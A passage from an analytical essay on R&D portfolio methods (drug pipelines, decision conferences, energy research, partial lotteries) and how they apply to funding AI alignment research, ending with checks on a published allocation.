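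| Keisler's simulation | Ranking rules and random choice | Value of simulated portfolios | Strong, but only for simulated projects |

Ram's experiment on combining scenarios with MCDA comes closest to a controlled test with real people. The greater robustness it found refers to how the chosen options performed in the analysis, not to what happened afterwards.

### SmithKline Beecham

SmithKline and Beecham merged in the late 1980s, and the new company had to decide which drug projects to fund. An HSTalks lecture describes the industry's usual practice as an adversarial process of "project champions", in which each team leader developed a pitch. A persuasive leader could win funding for a mediocre drug.

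The company replaced the pitches with a procedure that Sharpe and Keelin described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1998. Each team had to offer several plans, including one for more money, one for less, and one for stopping the project. Colleagues reviewed the plans and the estimates, and analysts valued every project in the same way. Managers then chose a combination of plans for the whole portfolio.

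The company reported that its portfolio became more valuable without costing more. *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (2013) puts the reported gain at 2.6 billion dollars in expected value, for an effort that cost several million. The article favours such methods but says it is very difficult to prove that they improve financial results.

The procedure itself produced the 2.6 billion dollar estimate, and people who took part in the work reported it. Some of it could come from random error. Suppose each project has four equally good plans, and each estimate of a plan's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The highest of four such errors is on average 1.03 standard deviations above zero. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate for every project would therefore make the portfolio appear about 21 percent more valuable, although its actual value would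 be unchanged.

Some of the gain was probably real. A team that has considered only one plan may have missed a cheaper one, and asking for alternatives is a simple way to find it. But a fund can't infer from the size of the gain how much the procedure would achieve elsewhere.

### AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca measured success by what happened to its drugs, which is better evidence than an estimate. Its research had been less productive than the industry average, and in 2011 it began a major change of strategy. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviews the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and identifies the five technical factors that mattered most. A project needed the right target in the body, the right tissue, the right safety, the right patients and the right commercial potential. These became the company's "5R" framework for deciding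 which projects to pursue.

AstraZeneca (2021) reports that the share of its candidate drugs that got through Phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016.

That is a big improvement, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of it came from the framework, because the company also changed many other things. *Six decades of evidence* lists target validation, modelling of how drugs move through the body, biomarkers, patient selection and safety assessment. AstraZeneca also says that 90 percent of its pipeline now uses precision medicine, which matches drugs to the patients most likely to benefit, up from 10 percent in 2009. Some of these changes put the framework into practice, but a company could have made them without it.

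The starting point also exaggerates the effect. AstraZeneca changed its strategy because the baseline years had gone badly, and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one whatever managers do.

Sources differ on whether the rest of the industry improved at the same time. Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier*, studied more than 50,000 drug projects and found that failure rates were lower for phases that began in 2010–2013 than in the previous decade, a statistically significant fall at every stage except Phase III. But an Endpoints News article about the departure of AstraZeneca's research chief reports that the industry's average success rate fell from 6 to 4 percent while AstraZeneca's rose. The two sources measure success differently, so both could be right, but AstraZeneca's gain looks much more impressive against the Endpoints average.

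The 19 percent also almost certainly combines results from different drugs at different stages. According to Schuhmacher and colleagues, a drug takes eight to ten years to get from its first test in people to approval, so hardly any candidate chosen in 2012 could have finished Phase III by 2016. Many of the drugs counted must have entered development before the framework existed.

Success rates calculated over a few years can also be unstable. Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate* describes a rise from 9 to 21 percent in a single annual update. Schuhmacher and colleagues find that 11.5 percent of Pfizer's drugs and 13.2 percent of AstraZeneca's (17 out of 129) won a first approval from 2006 to 2022, compared with an average of 14.3 percent for the 18 companies they studied. AstraZeneca had so few approvals that its underlying rate could be anywhere from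 about 8 to 20 percent, so even 17 years of one company's results can prove little. These figures don't refute AstraZeneca's improvement, because they mix its bad years with its good ones and leave out failures before the first human trial.

BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that AstraZeneca's data covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that novel biology would be a better test. Alignment research is more like novel biology.

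Even if the framework caused the whole improvement, the result would mainly support using clear criteria for each project, because the five factors don't cover how portfolios compare or which drugs would fail together.

### Decision conferences

A decision conference is a workshop in which the people competing for a budget build a scoring model together, with a facilitator's help. Phillips and Bana e Costa (2007), in *Transparent prioritisation, budgeting and resource allocation with multi-criteria decision analysis*, combine these workshops with MCDA. They want to win commitment as well as find a good allocation, because people who dislike a decision may resist carrying it out.

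They also point out that the best choices for individual departments are rarely the best for the organisation. Suppose two departments get 20 million dollars each, and every project costs 10 million. The first department has projects worth 50, 40 and 30 points, and the second has projects worth 20, 15 and 10. If each department funds its best two, the total is 125 points. Funding the best four projects overall would give 140 points, but the second department would lose half its budget. A conference lets that department's managers see the reason for the cut and object to it.

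Most accounts of decision conferences come from the people who run them. In their paper, Phillips and Bana e Costa thank the drug company Allergan for its support, which may have given them good access but doesn't make them neutral. Agreement is also a poor measure of decision quality. After discussion, the medical reviewers described earlier agreed more with others on their own panel but less with other panels.

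A funder could test for this by having two groups hold separate conferences on the same list of agendas. If the groups chose different portfolios, the result would depend heavily on who took part. For the fund in the running example, a second conference would cost very little compared with 60 million dollars.

### Energy research

In energy, official bodies recommended structured methods, but it is hard to find a budget that changed because of them. The US National Research Council reviewed the expected benefits of research at the Department of Energy, and in 2007 it recommended that the department use experts' probability estimates in funding decisions, as Baker and colleagues recount. A workshop at the department in 2010 set five priorities, including better elicitation and a regular forum for researchers and decision makers.

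The department did act on some of this advice. Milford, Henrion and colleagues (2021), in *Energy sector portfolio analysis with uncertainty*, explain that many of its detailed analyses had looked at each research activity in isolation and paid little attention to risk. It commissioned a model called the Stochastic Energy Deployment System, which works in three steps:

1. Experts give probability distributions for how far research would improve the cost and performance of each technology.
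2. The model repeatedly draws values from these distributions and simulates the energy system and the wider economy.
3. It estimates the costs and benefits of each research portfolio, and the chance that the country meets its technology goals.

Anadón, Baker and Bosetti's 2017 review in *Nature Energy* covers the same combination of expert judgement, energy models and decision rules. Like the model, it can help a government decide what to fund, but it doesn't test whether governments that use such analysis spend their money better.

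A method can improve decisions only if decision makers follow its advice. If following it would improve a portfolio by 10 points and they do so 30 percent of the time, the average gain is 3 points. An energy department needs budget approval from a legislature with other priorities. A small alignment fund has an advantage because the board that orders the analysis can also approve the grants.

### The case for partial lotteries

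If reviewers can't tell which of the good proposals is best, a funder could use a partial lottery. Reviewers accept the clearly strong proposals and reject the clearly weak ones, and the funder draws lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some exploratory grants since 2013.

The argument for a draw depends on how noisy the scores are. In the earlier example, the true values of agendas had a standard deviation of 5 points and the scores had an error of 10. If one proposal scores 62 and another 60, the first has only a 53 percent chance of being better, so a long meeting about which deserves the money would mostly waste time. With a 20-point lead, the chance is 74 percent, so ignoring the scores would throw away useful information.

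A lottery also limits the reward for polishing an application, since a slightly higher score within the middle group doesn't improve the chance of funding. But it could attract more low-quality applications if people come to think they can win funding with little effort. The first stage of review has to be strict enough to prevent that.

The other benefit is a fair comparison group. Suppose a programme like the Alignment Project accepted the best 40 proposals outright and drew lots for another 20 awards among the next 40. It could later compare the 20 winners with the 20 losers, who would differ only by chance. One round would probably be too small, because reliably detecting a rise from 30 to 60 percent in the share of projects that produced a useful result would take about 40 in each group, or two rounds. The funder could also test the reviewers' judgment by checking whether the higher-scoring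 winners did better than the lower-scoring ones.

A lottery makes little sense for the choice between whole portfolios. If the fund gives its three scenarios probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 percent, the expected score is 84 for IOT, 80 for PIO and 82 for a coin toss between them. The fund would do better to choose IOT, and perhaps use lotteries to choose among small projects within a programme.

### What carries over to alignment

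#### Nobody observes an avoided catastrophe

Unlike a drug company or an energy agency, an alignment fund gets almost no feedback on its main goal. In S2, IOT would cut the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 32 percent. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that the portfolio worked as expected or did nothing. If no catastrophe happens, the chance that it worked rises only to

$$\frac{0.68}{0.68 + 0.60} \approx 53\%$$

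Decades of safety would leave this person almost as uncertain as before.

Comparisons between portfolios still work, because dominance and regret are calculated from the fund's scores whether or not anyone can check them. The danger is that wrong scores can stay wrong for years. The fund can at least check parts of them. People can observe whether a result arrived in time and whether developers used it, so only the cut in risk has to remain almost pure judgement. (For small projects, a lottery also helps to show what would have happened without the grant.)

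#### There is no long record of success rates

Roughly one drug in ten succeeds in trials, and a drug company can start from that rate and adjust it for the drug in question. No comparable figure exists for alignment agendas, so a funder has to guess the average it corrects its scores towards.

Several funders could copy AstraZeneca's review of its own failures by pooling their completed grants and asking why each one fell short. The researchers might have failed to get a result, got one too late, or produced something that developers ignored. Even 40 grants could show whether adoption fails more often than research does, which would affect every programme's score.

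Alignment funders would have to choose their measure of success carefully. In IDEA Collider's *Innovation & Asymmetric Learning in Pharma*, Menelas Pangalos, AstraZeneca's former research chief, recalls that the company had looked like one of the most productive in the industry by the number of drug candidates it put into trials, but few of them went on to succeed. Counting papers can mislead alignment funders in a similar way, especially now that AI agents can produce them in large numbers.

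A high success rate can mislead too. AbbVie had the lowest approval rate of the 18 companies, at 8.1 percent, but its drug Humira had total sales of nearly 200 billion dollars. A fund that tried to maximise its share of successful grants would favour small, safe projects in P and never support N.

#### No single body holds the budget

SmithKline Beecham's managers could move money between teams, but nobody can move it between the foundations, governments and companies that fund alignment research. These funders are in the position of the two departments in the earlier example, so each could choose well and the field as a whole could still lose value.

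The method still works if the fund treats other funders' plans as part of the situation and scores only what its own money adds. Funders could recover some of the lost value by sharing their scores, since they may find that one is about to fund its fifth-best option while another can't afford its second-best. Coefficient Giving is big enough to apply portfolio methods to a large part of the field on its own.

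#### Applicants can game the scores

Teams at drug companies also exaggerate their chances of success, but clinical trials eventually expose the error. An alignment researcher who overstates the chance of a useful theorem may never face such a test. The experts who could catch the overstatement often work in the same small field and apply for funding themselves.

Small exaggerations compound when the parts of a score are multiplied. If programme T's supporters overstate each part of its score in S3 by a fifth, the chance of a result rises from 0.6 to 0.72, the chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.6 and the cut in risk from 15 to 18 percentage points. None of these looks absurd, but the score rises from 45 to 78, an increase of 73 percent.

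SmithKline Beecham's procedure offers some protection because reviewers outside the team can check each estimate before anyone calculates the total, and teams that have to describe a cheaper plan reveal something about what the extra money is for. A team can still deliberately make its cheaper plan look hopeless, so the fund should ask a reviewer to sketch one as well. Publishing the criteria lets critics challenge them, but it also lets applicants see what to exaggerate. The fund could publish the criteria and keep the choice of reviewers private until after the decision.

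### Checks on a finished allocation

A reader can learn a lot from a finished allocation without repeating the whole analysis. Suppose the fund publishes its decision to buy IOT, based on probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 percent.

The choice between IOT and its closest rival, PIO, depends only on T and P, because both portfolios contain I and O. T is worth 24 points on average and P is worth 20. P would catch up if T's score in S3 fell from 45 to 35, which would happen if the chance of a result in time were 47 percent instead of 60, or if the probability of S3 fell from 40 to 33 percent, with the rest split evenly between S1 and S2. A critic should therefore concentrate on T's score in S3 and the probability of S3. If readers can't find such numbers in a published allocation, they can't tell which estimates they would have to dispute to reject it.

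**Does the choice change under plausible scores?** Changing one score at a time can make a choice look safer than it is. If every score has an independent error of 5 points, the probability that T is really better than P is about 83 percent. With errors of 10 points, it falls to 69 percent. Even so, with errors of 5 points, knowing the true scores of T and P would gain the fund only about 0.4 points on average, so further argument about those scores may not be worth the time. Errors that all the experts share could lead to much larger losses. The test should also include a future that the fund left out, such as the 2029 snapshot in which powerful systems come soon but work on unfamiliar principles.

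**Did the fund record dissent?** Averaging the experts' scores can hide the fact that expert A would have bought PIO. The fund should record each expert's scores and probabilities, under a name or code, and any reasons for disagreeing with the final choice, so that a reader can work out which portfolio each expert would have bought. If the record shows no disagreement, the fund most likely asked people who think alike or didn't write down what they said.

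**Which forecasts can somebody mark within a year?** The fund could publish a probability for each of these, to check in December 2027:

| Programme | Forecast | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| I | A leading developer uses a monitor from the programme on a deployed model | Chance of adoption |
| O | Debate still helps non-experts catch planted errors when the debaters are newer models | Chance of a result |
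| T | Experimenters confirm a theorem's assumptions in a real training run | Chance of a result |

The Brier score is a simple way to grade a forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

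Three forecasts are too few to show much, so the fund should ask each expert for many more. If an expert gives 20 unrelated events a 70 percent chance each and those probabilities are accurate, about 14 should happen, and there is only about a 5 percent chance that 10 or fewer will. Twenty forecasts are therefore enough to reveal serious overconfidence, but not to distinguish a good forecaster from a slightly better one. The estimated cuts in risk won't be tested this way, so the fund should label them as unchecked wherever it publishes the scores.
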